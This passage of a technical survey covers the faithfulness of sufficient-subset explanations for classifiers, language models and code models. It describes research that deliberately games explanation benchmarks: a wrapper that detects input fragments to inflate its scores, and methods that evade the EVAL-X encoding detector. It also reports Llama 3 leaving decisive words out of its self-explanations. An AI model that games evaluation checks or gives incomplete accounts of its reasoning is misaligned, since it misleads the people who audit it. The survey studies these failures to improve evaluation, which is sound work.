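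They applied the new score, STRIPE-X, to explanations from the language model Llama 3. Each review had the form "My day was … and the movie was …", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt asked for the sentiment about the film and all the words the answer was based on. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 gave the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. A reader would wrongly conclude that only the adjective mattered. The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the limit of −0.69 for methods that don't encode.

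### Raising the scores without changing the predictions

Encoding changes the explanation, but Hsia and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, change only how the model treats fragments of the input. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

They put a wrapper around a trained classifier. A second network, the case detector, first determines whether the input is an ordinary text, the selected words of some text, or a text with its selected words removed. In the last two cases it also identifies the label that the classifier had predicted for the full text. The wrapper then acts as follows:

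1. For an ordinary text, it returns the classifier's own output.
2. For selected words alone, it returns the original label with a confidence of 1.
3. For a text without its selected words, it gives the original label a confidence of 0.

If the classifier's confidence on the full text is c, a perfect detector would raise the comprehensiveness score to c and lower the sufficiency score to c − 1, the best possible values. In the experiments, the classifiers and detectors were versions of the language model BERT, and an explanation was the top 10% of words by some importance ranking. The table gives the scores before and after wrapping, and a lower sufficiency score is better. Integrated gradients weights words by how sensitive the output is to them.

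| Dataset and ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |

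Performance on ordinary texts was unchanged on these two datasets but fell by up to 1.5 points on two others, because the detector sometimes mistook a full text for a fragment. Sufficiency had less room to improve, since the film-review classifier was already 86% confident on the selected words alone. On the question-answering dataset MultiRC, even randomly chosen words scored 0.75 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, while LIME's words scored 0.31 without it.

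The wrapped model answers ordinary reviews by running the original classifier unchanged. Yet a subset can be sufficient in one model and not in the other. This also happened with the two versions of the toy model that differed only in how they treated masks, although that difference came from accidents of training and this one is deliberate. A designer could even make the word "the" sufficient for every positive review without changing the model's answer on any natural text, and no test on natural inputs would reveal it.

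Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, using two methods. The first takes the model's prediction and picks the words of the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. With ten such words, EVAL-X was right for 83.7% of film reviews, against 92.5% for the model itself, and with 100 words it reached 92.4%. They count a gap of more than ten points as detection, so the method went undetected. The second method searches for a word that makes the evaluator give the desired label. With access to the evaluator, one word is enough. Without access, they trained four copies of the evaluator and combined their votes, and the method went undetected with 50 words or more.

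It is debatable whether the first method is encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense, because words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. EVAL-X correctly counts them as evidence about the label. But the method used nothing from the model except its answer, so the words it selected can't show how the model reached that answer. Other scores also fail to measure what an explanation reveals about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* proves that an importance map can get a better ROAR score even after processing that removes all its information about the model.

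A similar problem affects research that describes in words what individual features inside a language model respond to. In one common test, another language model, the scorer, reads short texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that in stored tests for GPT-2, the genuine examples nearly always had a mark on the middle token. A rule that checked only for this mark had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The paper recommends trusting a score only if the scorer beats every rule that doesn't use the description.

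### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, are more favourable to optimising the scores. They suggest that researchers who accept sufficiency and comprehensiveness as measures of quality could search directly for the explanation that scores best.

Each explanation ranks all the words, and the scores average over keeping or deleting the top word, the top two, and so on. A beam search builds the ranking from the most important word down, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, the search scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness (higher is better) and 0.020 on sufficiency (lower is better). LIME, the best of the existing methods, scored 0.682 and 0.033. The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME.

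Zhou and Shah then checked whether the search had merely exploited the scores. It also came first on a different measure, the share of words one must delete in ranked order to change the decision (25%, against 28% for LIME). They also trained models on data with random labels and planted clues, so a model could do well only by using the clues. The search found single planted words every time, as LIME did. It was the most precise method for whole planted sentences when only one class had them (0.92, against 0.84 for LIME), but not when both classes did (0.67 against 0.72). They recommend the method to practitioners, and suggest ultimately judging explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to people's work.

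This is compatible with Hsia and colleagues' result. Zhou and Shah keep the model fixed and improve the explanation, so a better score describes that model's behaviour when words are missing. The planted clues are the stronger evidence, because the right answer there doesn't come from the score. But any problem with the model's answers on fragments also affects the search, and high scores are no reason to prefer a model whose developers could have trained it to produce them.

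### An opponent that picks misleading evidence

Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which Wäldchen and colleagues described in 2024, try to prevent encoding by adding a second selector with the opposite aim. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, explain and extend the method. Merlin picks features that help the predictor, Arthur, find the right class. Morgana picks features that should lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them made the selection, and may decline to answer. Two measures describe the outcome:

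completeness = P(Arthur is right on Merlin's selection),

soundness = P(Arthur is right or declines on Morgana's selection).

Arthur trains on a weighted sum of the losses from both selections. This defeats the full-stop code, because Morgana can pick the full stop from a negative review and make Arthur answer "positive". It also works against the hidden use of "Iran". If Arthur answers "negative" when shown "disappointed", Morgana can pick the same word from "I was not disappointed". Arthur therefore has to rely on features that rarely occur in the other classes.

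The theory guarantees that Merlin's features nearly determine the class if Arthur makes few errors with either selector and two further assumptions hold. One assumption is about how features correlate across classes, and the other is about how strong Morgana is compared with Merlin. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that one can't in general estimate either from data. A weak Morgana would make soundness look good whether or not Merlin's selections are informative. An Arthur that always declined to classify would also have perfect soundness, so the two measures have to be read together.

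On raw pixels from ImageNet, a collection of varied photographs, the method reached only 35% completeness, with 99.7% soundness. Turan and colleagues replaced the pixels with concepts. For photographs, these are scores for how well the image matches each phrase in a long list. With 32 concepts per image, completeness rose to 67%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network, and soundness was 99.9%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, completeness was 83%, slightly above the ordinary network's 81%. But the concepts come from another neural network, and the game doesn't explain how that network derives them from pixels. Turan and colleagues tested only images and left text to future work.

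These games make encoding much harder, but they don't show that a selection is complete. In the toy review, Merlin could select "excellent" and leave out "superb", and Morgana could not exploit this as long as "excellent" is rare in negative reviews. The guarantee also concerns what the selected features reveal about the true class, not how Merlin chose them. Since all three networks train together, the explanations apply to the new model, not to a classifier already in use.

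## Training and proof as ways to make sufficient subsets faithful

Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on incomplete texts so that fragments would no longer be unfamiliar inputs. Vafa and colleagues did the same with language models and defined exactly what a model should predict from a fragment.

### Averaging over the missing words

The requirement, known as compatibility, is that a model's prediction from some of the words should equal the average of its predictions over everything the missing words might have been, weighted by how likely each possibility is. For a three-word text whose second word is missing, this means

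p(y₃ | y₁) = Σₖ f(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k) · f(y₂ = k | y₁),

where f is the model's own prediction and k runs through the vocabulary. The toy model fails this requirement. When "excellent" is the only visible word, it gives "positive" a probability of 0.881, but the average over the random fillings used earlier is 0.619. At a threshold of 0.85, "excellent" is therefore sufficient only because the toy model treats a mask as a neutral word instead of an unknown one.

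Nobody can compute this average for a long text. With 50,000 possible tokens and ten of them missing, the sum has about 10^47 terms. Vafa and colleagues instead train the model to approximate it through word dropout, which hides random words and still asks for the next one. They maximise the average of

Σₜ log f(yₜ | the words of S before position t)

over texts y from the training data and random sets of positions S. Jethani and colleagues had shown that a model that fully maximises this objective predicts, from any subset, exactly what the data warrant.

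One experiment compared two small transformers, one trained with word dropout and one without, on an artificial language. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then the majority digit. The two models predicted full strings equally well. When given only some of the digits, the model trained without word dropout ignored the uncertainty about the hidden ones, while the model trained with it stayed close to the correct probabilities. For example, the correct probability of a majority of 1s is 0.60 if the only visible digit is a 1, and 0.79 if the only visible digits are three 1s.

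The same language shows that even in a perfectly compatible model, a sufficient subset can leave out digits that the decision depends on. In a string with nine 1s and eight 0s, changing any one of the 1s reverses the correct answer, so a model that has learned the language depends on all nine. Yet given just one of those 1s and the equals sign, a perfectly compatible model assigns "1" a probability of 0.60. If the decision is defined as the most probable output, that one digit is a sufficient subset. The model's answer on the fragment is sensible, but it is a guess about the hidden digits, whereas its answer on the full string takes every digit into account.

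Without such training, GPT-2 can predict poorly when earlier words are hidden. If the only visible word is "the" at the very start of a text, it predicts a reasonable next word, but if "the" comes later and everything before it is hidden, its top prediction is another "the". In ordinary training, a word in a later position always came with all the words before it. Fine-tuning with word dropout removed the repetition.

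If each word has an even chance of staying in a random training subset, a text of 1,024 tokens nearly always keeps about half its words, and the model never learns to handle the handful of words in a typical explanation. Vafa and colleagues used the full text half the time. The other half, they first picked how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picked that many words at random. Fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters this way took 15 hours on one graphics processor, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse afterwards.

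### Shorter subsets with fewer distractions

Vafa and colleagues added words in each method's order until the model made its original prediction, so all the subsets they compared were sufficient, and they needed another test of faithfulness. In one of their templates, the narrator's flight lands in Japan, an aside in brackets mentions a bad dream, and the text ends just before the name of the capital. GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo" with or without the aside, so they reasoned that a faithful subset should contain "Japan" and nothing from the aside.

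| Order in which words were added | Average subset, in tokens | Subsets with nothing from the aside |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, after fine-tuning | 7.1 | 43% |
| Greedy search, original GPT-2 | 13.1 | 30% |
| Attention, all layers, after fine-tuning | 14.5 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer, after fine-tuning | 16.7 | 13% |

Nearly all the subsets contained the key word, whatever the method. Fine-tuning almost halved the length of the greedy subsets, which suggests that many of the extra words had been needed only to keep GPT-2's output from going wrong on fragments. In the 40 cases where an exhaustive search was feasible, the greedy subsets were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible. But more than half of them still included something from the aside. The test also assumes that GPT-2 ignores the aside in the full text because the aside is unnecessary, but unnecessary words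 can still affect a model's output.

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues used a translation model. They joined pairs of unrelated German sentences and their English translations, so that no word of one translation should depend on the other German sentence. The greedy subsets contained an average of 0.12 words from the wrong German sentence, against 0.40 for the best of the other methods. However, 9% of the greedy subsets contained at least one such word, against 6% for that other method.

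They also collected human explanations for 107 story passages. One person ranked the words by how much they helped to predict the last word of the passage, and another saw the ranked words one at a time until they guessed the last word. People needed 6.0 words on average, while the greedy subsets had 17.9 tokens and the next shortest had 48.7. Greedy subsets also overlapped most with the human ones (a score of 0.35 out of 1, against 0.28), but this mainly reflects their length, because the attention ranking was ahead after the first five tokens. Agreement with people is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

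### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the developer Guide Labs, makes training on incomplete inputs part of its definition of faithfulness. Guide Labs calls the two requirements described earlier agreement and validity. For a stated family of interventions, such as masking words, agreement means that

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the actual change in the score of an output token after an intervention, Δℓ̂ is the change one would predict from the explanation without running the model again, and ξ is the allowed error. Validity is the requirement that the model's training included inputs altered in this way.

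Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to fill in masked words. Training masks each block of text at its own random rate, so the model has to predict words from text with gaps. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is good evidence that a useful language model can satisfy validity for masked words from the start.

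The evidence for agreement is weaker for input words. Steerling-8B weights each word using integrated gradients, which follows the model's output along a path from the mask token's embedding to the word's embedding. Training uses masks and words, never blends of the two, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the points on this path as states that the model was trained on. The paper's four interpretability measures all concern concepts, such as "state elections", whose contributions to each output score add up exactly. None of them tests whether the weights on words predict the effect of masking those words. The exact sums also cover only the last step of the computation, after the network has derived the concepts from the text.

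### A network that marks its own evidence

Random masking prepares a model for fragments in general, but Bassan, Eliav and Gur object that it leaves open which features to hide and how many, and that it may hide critical features and harm the model's performance. In their method, sufficient subset training, the network itself selects the fragments. Its shared hidden layers produce two outputs, the usual prediction h₁(x) and a list h₂(x) with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features whose number is at least 0.5 form the subset S.

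Each training step runs the network twice, first on the full input and then on an input that keeps S and replaces the rest. The network minimises

L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card,

where L_pred penalises wrong predictions on the full input, L_faith penalises a prediction on the second input that differs from the first prediction, and L_card is the sum of the numbers in h₂(x), which keeps the subset small. The weights λ and ξ set the balance (this ξ is unrelated to the allowed error above).

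In the toy model, ξ can determine whether the network selects one word or two. Suppose that the model's prediction part stays fixed, λ is 1, and h₂ gives a number near 1 for each selected word and near 0 for the others. Selecting "excellent" gives a faithfulness loss of −log 0.881 = 0.127, and selecting both "excellent" and "superb" gives 0.007. Adding the second word therefore lowers the total loss only if ξ is below 0.12. Above that, the network should select only one word, although "superb" contributed just as much to the decision as "excellent".

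The missing features can be replaced according to any of the three definitions of sufficiency. The robust version, called robust masking, uses an adversarial attack to search within a distance ε for values that would change the prediction. The attack adjusts the missing features step by step in the most damaging direction.

For text, Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained BERT on film reviews (IMDB) and sentence pairs (SNLI), with mask tokens as the baseline. The table shows the subset's average share of the text and how often the subset alone preserved the prediction. Anchors and Carter and colleagues' search explained ordinary models.

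| Method | IMDB: size | IMDB: sufficient | SNLI: size | SNLI: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | 29% | 98% | 39% | 96% |
| Carter and colleagues' search | 23% | 98% | 13% | 49% |
| Anchors | 1% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The trained network produces an explanation in about a thousandth of a second, while the other two methods take 15 to 95 seconds, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The 49% for Carter and colleagues' search is surprising, because the search checks each subset on the model before returning it. The result would make sense if the search used a different filler or threshold from the test. Anchors is designed to find subsets that are sufficient under random replacements, and 89% of its subsets for film reviews met that standard.

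With random words as the filler, networks trained by sufficient subset training marked 50% of each film review and 54% of each sentence pair, and about 95% of these subsets were sufficient. Sizes this close to half are suspicious because of an experiment on handwritten digits. Bassan, Eliav and Gur found there that when ξ is close to zero, h₂ hardly changes from its random starting state, so the network marks about half the input. The prediction part then learns to predict from that arbitrary half. Something similar may explain the sizes in the text models, at least in part.

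For images with robust masking, the subsets were much smaller: 1.4% of the pixels for digits, 13% for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for ImageNet. They survived the attack in 99%, 90% and 81% of cases, respectively. Accuracy rose slightly for digits, but fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Each training step takes at least twice the usual computation. Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, used the same training for networks that predict the next event in a business process, such as a loan application. They report no loss of performance, and subsets that were sufficient more often than those from Anchors.

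### Encoding remains possible

Bassan, Eliav and Gur call the share of sufficient subsets "faithfulness", but nothing in their objective prevents encoding. The network could adopt the code of full stops and commas from the earlier example and learn to give the matching answer whenever masks replace every other token. L_faith would be close to zero, and L_card would be as low as a one-token subset allows. Since L_pred applies only to full reviews, accuracy needn't suffer. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed the predict, select, verify order to rule this out, but here the predictor also trains on the selected subsets, so it can learn the code.

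One advantage over a select-then-predict model is that users receive an answer computed from the full input, so a code in the selection would corrupt the explanation but not the answer.

One of the results for digits looks very much like encoding. When random values replaced the missing pixels, the network marked 0.65% of each image, about five of 784 pixels, and 99% of these subsets preserved the prediction. Five pixels surrounded by noise seem far too few to distinguish ten digits by their values alone. But most pixels in these images are pure black, and a pure black pixel stands out among random greys, so the network may be able to detect which positions it marked and infer the digit from them. Jethani and colleagues found that a single pixel was enough for this with L2X.

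The main experiments measure size, time and sufficiency, but don't test for encoding. EVAL-X would test for it directly, and one could also train the prediction part on random subsets, as REAL-X does.

### Proving that a subset suffices

An attack can fail to find a damaging replacement even when one exists, but a neural-network verifier can sometimes prove that none does. Given a subset S, the verifier checks whether any input keeps the original values in S, stays within ε of the original elsewhere, and receives a different decision. If it proves that no such input exists, S is robustly sufficient within that distance.

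Bassan, Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes three features, each between 0 and 1. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. To check whether the second and third features suffice, we fix them and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron multiplies the three features by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the rest of the network gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the network picks class 2 whatever the first feature is.

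The standard method for finding a minimal subset is the single pass described earlier, which tries to free each feature in turn. An image with 784 pixels needs 784 queries to the verifier, and each query may take a long time.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues save time by first working on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range certain to contain the original network's output, so any proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. In a simplified version of their example, merging three hidden neurons and fixing the second and third features gives ranges of 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, which still proves that these two features suffice. With only the third feature fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap and leave the question undecided. Splitting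 one neuron off again narrows them to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the third feature is enough by itself.

When a proof fails, the method takes an input that seems to change the decision and runs the original network on it. If the decision does change, the feature has to stay in the subset. Otherwise, the method enlarges the small network and tries again. The small network starts with 10% of the neurons, and the method adds 10% each time.

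| Images | ε | Average time, original network | Average time, with merging | Subset at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 204 of 784 pixels (100 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 308 of 1,024 pixels (1,000 s) |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 231 of 1,024 pixels (10,000 s) |

These networks are small (the one for digits has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons), yet an explanation for one traffic sign takes almost three hours. The subsets are also large, and their size depends heavily on ε. For digits, the average subset grew from 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 to 219 at ε = 0.012. Nothing about the images makes either value of ε more correct.

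Subsets from Carter and colleagues' search passed the same test for 22% of the digits, 6% of the traffic signs and none of the CIFAR-10 images. This doesn't contradict their claim, which is only that the subsets are sufficient when average values fill the rest of the input. But the low pass rates do suggest caution about results based on attacks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that 98% of such subsets for digits survived an attack with ε = 0.12, a much larger distance. They used a different network, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the attack may have missed counterexamples for some of the surviving subsets. Verifiers err in the opposite direction, by failing to prove some true statements.

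The standard method keeps a feature in the subset whenever the verifier runs out of time, so the subset for a large network can cover much of the image. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) separates the features that provably can change the decision from those on which the verifier reached no conclusion. This produced readable explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units, which is a large advance. However, the paper's example comes from a network trained to make such proofs easier.

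Another approach is to build models that are easier to verify, such as neural additive models. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* verifies their small networks one at a time and needs only a logarithmic number of queries to find a minimum sufficient subset. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends this to models whose terms can combine several features, where a linear number of queries is enough if the combinations have a suitable structure. According to the same paper, verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

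### What a small distance means for words

Making a pixel slightly brighter gives another possible image, but a word can't be changed slightly to give another word. A verifier can instead check every point within a distance ε of the word's embedding. If ε is small, this region may contain no other word's embedding, so the proof covers many points that correspond to no text but doesn't cover replacing "good" with "bad". If ε is large enough to include other words, the region also contains many points between word embeddings, any of which may prevent a proof.

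Bassan, Elboher and colleagues included one language benchmark in their tests, safeNLP, which covers medical safety and is the only language dataset in the annual verification competition. For a network with few nonlinear units, they found subsets averaging 6.7 features in under a second. They applied the changes to an embedding of the input, which they say preserves its meaning. The features in these subsets therefore appear to be coordinates of the embedding, so a user would learn little from them about which words sufficed.

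It would be more meaningful to list permitted substitutes for each free word and prove that no combination of them changes the decision. With ten substitutes for each of 20 free words there are 10^20 texts, so the verifier would have to cover them all at once instead of checking each one. Such a proof for a large language model is well beyond the methods described here.

### Guarantees that hold on average

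Probabilistic sufficiency avoids the need to cover every case. For a single decision, however, even a minimal subset with such a guarantee is NP-hard to compute. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that the problem becomes much easier when the explanation is global, meaning that one set of features has to suffice on average over all inputs:

average over x of Pr[d(v) = d(x), given that v matches x on S] ≥ δ,

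where x and v come from the same distribution. If that distribution is a fixed dataset, a minimal global subset takes only polynomial time to compute, even for a neural network. There is also a fast way to get within a constant factor of the smallest one.

This is because the probability averaged over inputs never falls when a feature is added, although it can fall for a single input. In the toy model with random fillings, two random reviews get the same decision with probability 0.534. This rises to 0.638 if they must share the word in the first slot. Requiring a shared word divides the reviews into smaller groups, and on average the decisions within these groups are at least as uniform as before.

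This suits data in which each feature has a fixed meaning, such as age or income. For reviews, nobody would want a global explanation to include "the seventh word" as a feature. A fixed dataset also causes problems with long texts. If only one review has "ruby" as its twelfth word, no other review in the dataset matches it on that word, so "ruby" is sufficient with probability 1, whatever the model does with it.

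### Sufficient, but not necessarily relied on

If a verifier proves robust sufficiency over every possible input, no replacement of the words outside the subset can reverse the decision, so the choice of filler no longer matters. In the review "excellent superb excellent", the toy model's total is 8, and any two of the words guarantee "positive" even if the third becomes the worst possible word. The standard method frees the first word and returns the other two. The proof is correct, but the returned subset omits a word that added 3 to the total, as much as each of the others.

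The same property could be proved of the lookup table described earlier, and the table would also be perfectly compatible if its entries for masked reviews held the correct averages. Therefore, neither compatibility nor proof can show how a model produced its answer.

Training can bring a sufficient subset closer to the part of the input the model relies on. With word dropout or sufficient subset training, the model's response to a fragment can be learned instead of accidental. But both methods, like the extra training by Hase and colleagues, produce a new model. The fine-tuned GPT-2 predicts ordinary text as well as the original, but it may not use the same words to do so. An auditor therefore can't use either method to explain a decision that a bank's existing model made last year.

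## Evidence from models of source code

The auditor can still search the existing model's input for a sufficient subset, as researchers have often done with models that read source code. Code allows some checks that film reviews and photographs don't. A program analysis tool can often detect whether a shortened program still contains the original bug. Renaming a variable throughout a program usually leaves its behaviour unchanged, so if a model's answer to a question about that behaviour changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. But code has a strict grammar, so many deletions leave text that no longer parses.

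### Deleting most of a method

Rabin and colleagues built SIVAND, a tool that applies delta debugging to models of code. The table shows its steps on the Android method "onCreate". The model Code2Vec has to predict the name in the method's header, and SIVAND deleted characters as long as the prediction stayed correct.

| What is left | Score for "onCreate" |
|---|---|
| the whole method | 1.0 |
| `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 0.99 |
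| `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte); View(s); }` | 0.98 |
| `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte);(s); }` | 0.62 |
| `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` | 0.46 |
| `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` | 0.86 |
| `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 0.79 |

Most of the Android cues disappear early, with almost no change in the score. Deleting the leftover "View" then lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.62, and a few deletions later it rises from 0.46 back to 0.86. Rabin and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the method was becoming irregular. If so, the scores partly reflect debris such as stray brackets and semicolons, which the original method doesn't contain. "View" made a large difference to the score of one fragment but is absent from the last one, so the last fragment is a poor guide to what influenced the model during the deletions, let alone at the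 start.

For the main results, SIVAND deleted whole tokens from programs that the models had handled correctly. In the naming task, the remaining code had to parse. In the misused-variable task, every occurrence of a variable had to stay because the model answers by selecting one of them. The percentages include only tokens that SIVAND was allowed to delete. The last column gives the share of surviving tokens that also ranked high in the network's attention on the full program.

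| Model | Task | Deleted | Shared with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | method naming | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Code2Seq | method naming | 61.2% | 72.6% |
| Recurrent network | misused variable | 93.6% | no attention |
| Transformer | misused variable | 89.4% | 85.9% |

The two models that detect misused variables therefore need hardly anything besides the variables, though the experiment can't show how many of the variables they need. The overlap with attention is useful evidence because attention comes from the full program, while the fragments come from the model's answers on shortened programs. The support is only moderate, since a token can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer.

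The average share of the input that could be deleted was almost the same for right predictions (62.9%) and wrong ones (64.8%). The size of the remaining fragment therefore does not indicate whether a prediction is right.

The grammar affects the naming results more than the percentages suggest. For Code2Vec, SIVAND tried about 351 candidates per method. Only 37 parsed, and 34 of those preserved the prediction. To show that a token is needed, the search has to find a candidate that parses, lacks the token and gets a different name. On average, only about three candidates per method parsed and got a different name, so most of the tokens in a final fragment probably survived because Java's grammar required them.

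Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, deleted whole branches of the program's syntax tree so that every candidate would parse. The new version removed 20% more tokens than the earlier one, in 70% fewer steps. The unit of deletion also affected which fragment remained. For one method that Code2Seq named "main", deleting characters left a fragment with the identifier "Main" in the body, deleting tokens left one containing the argument "args", and deleting branches left the method's signature. Rabin, Hussain and Alipour welcome these as additional explanations, but someone who saw only one of them would get a different idea of the model than someone who saw another.

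They also tested the fragments by renaming one variable at a time to "var". The table gives the percentage of renamings that changed the prediction. A "key" variable is one that appeared in at least half of the reduced programs with the same method name.

| What they renamed | Code2Vec | Code2Seq |
|---|---|---|
| any variable in the full program | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| a key variable in the full program | 18.1% | 37.9% |
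| any variable in the reduced program | 46.6% | 65.0% |

The second row is the best evidence in either study that reduction finds something the model uses on the full input, because the variables were renamed in the full program and renaming the key ones changed the model's answer more often than renaming the rest. But most renamings of key variables still left the answer unchanged. The models' answers also depended far more on names in the fragments than in the full programs, which suggests that reduction had removed other evidence.

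### Whether the fragment still contains the bug

Suneja and colleagues used the same kind of search on vulnerability detectors and added a check on the result. Their method, P2IM, starts with a program that the detector has correctly flagged as vulnerable and deletes tokens as long as the detector keeps flagging it. P2IM accepts only fragments that compile and contain no new bug. Infer, a separate tool that looks for bugs without running the program, then checks whether the original bug is still there.

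The result is a measure called signal-aware recall:

signal-aware recall = TP′ / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of vulnerable programs that the detector flags, FN is the number it misses, and TP′ is the number it flags whose final fragment still contains the bug. Ordinary recall has TP in place of TP′. If a detector flags 95 of 100 vulnerable programs but the bug survives in only 58 of the fragments, its recall is 95% and its signal-aware recall is 58%.

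The experiments covered three network designs and three datasets. Two of the datasets, s-bAbI and Juliet, contain artificial programs, and the third contains code from real projects on GitHub. The last column is signal-aware recall divided by recall, which is the share of detections where the bug survived.

| Dataset | Network | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Bug survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | convolutional | 95.4 | 58.4 | 61% |
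| s-bAbI | recurrent | 95.9 | 59.6 | 62% |
| s-bAbI | graph | 99.7 | 62.7 | 63% |
| Juliet | convolutional | 99.9 | 77.0 | 77% |
| Juliet | recurrent | 98.6 | 76.0 | 77% |
| Juliet | graph | 99.9 | 76.8 | 77% |
| GitHub | convolutional | 54.9 | 46.2 | 84% |
| GitHub | recurrent | 61.8 | 52.4 | 85% |
| GitHub | graph | 69.8 | 60.8 | 87% |

Suneja and colleagues summarise this as a drop from the high 90s to below 60, which is true of only two of the nine rows. On real code the detectors missed many more bugs, but when they did flag one, the fragment usually still contained it.

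One of the Juliet programs reserves room for 10 characters and copies a longer text into it. The final fragment still creates the space and the text, but its loop copies nothing, so the overflow can't happen. The detector flags it anyway. This is an error on a program that compiles, and it counts against the detector whether or not the fragment is a faithful explanation. Such errors are easier to identify here than in the earlier experiments on language, where it was hard to say what the right answer to a one-word question would be.

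The error's implications for the original program are harder to judge. A fragment can compile and still be unlike the training data, and a loop that runs forever and does nothing is probably rare there. The detector may also have responded to both the overflow in the full program and some accidental pattern, either of which would have been enough for its decision. The search can then remove the overflow and keep only the accidental pattern. Suneja and colleagues call their measure an upper bound because a still smaller fragment might lack the bug, but when either pattern is enough, the measure would make the detector look worse than it is.

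Other features of the method also inflate the detector's results. Between 11% and 15% of the flagged programs in Juliet and GitHub couldn't be shortened at all, mostly because of compilation problems in the cases Suneja and colleagues examined. These programs still contain their bugs, so they probably count as successes. The amount of code that could be deleted was also nearly identical for the three networks on each dataset (38.8, 38.9 and 38.9% on Juliet). The networks have such different designs that these amounts would be unlikely to be so close if the networks' predictions determined where deletion stopped. In most cases, deletion seems to have stopped because removing more code would have kept the program from compiling. A bug can then remain simply because the code around it has to compile.

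### Requiring necessity as well

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, argue that sufficiency alone is the wrong target. They divide a program into "wheat", the features that are the reason for a prediction, and "chaff", everything else. The wheat must be part of the program, sufficient for the prediction, and necessary for it, meaning that removing the wheat changes the prediction. It must also be minimum, so that no smaller part meets these three conditions.

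Their main example is a method that fetches a list, checks a position, inserts a new item there, sends a notification and writes "Add item;" to a log. A network called seq-GNN correctly names it "addItem" with a probability of 0.743. Two small parts of it are sufficient:

| Part | Prediction from this part alone | Prediction without this part |
|---|---|---|
| `mItems.add();` | "addItem" | "retQueue" |
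| `log("Add item;");` | "addItem" | "addItem", with scores almost unchanged |

A search for sufficient subsets could return the log message. Wang and colleagues think this would be a mistake, because the network doesn't need the message, "let alone use it". They are right that the network doesn't need it. An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the message, as "excellent" in the toy review shows, but their claim is plausible here because the scores hardly changed either.

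This example has another oddity, which Wang and colleagues don't mention. The log message is sufficient by itself, yet removing `mItems.add();` changes the prediction to "retQueue" even though the log message is still in the method. The other statements must therefore prevent the log message from having the effect it has alone. So sufficiency isn't monotone for this network, and the network's response to the log message alone is little evidence of that message's role in the full method.

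This also causes trouble for delta debugging. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the same method with both conditions, it got stuck at five tokens: "size", "return", "mItems", "add" and "position". Three of these are superfluous, but removing any one of them alone makes the rest insufficient. Their own search has two steps:

1. Reduce tries every single statement, then every pair, then every three, and stops at the first size where some combination is both sufficient and necessary. Here it finds the statement that inserts the item.
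2. Mutate takes that statement and tries to delete each element. If it can't delete a name, it tries replacing it with a word the model has never seen. Both conditions must hold after every change. Here it deletes the two arguments and leaves `mItems.add();`.

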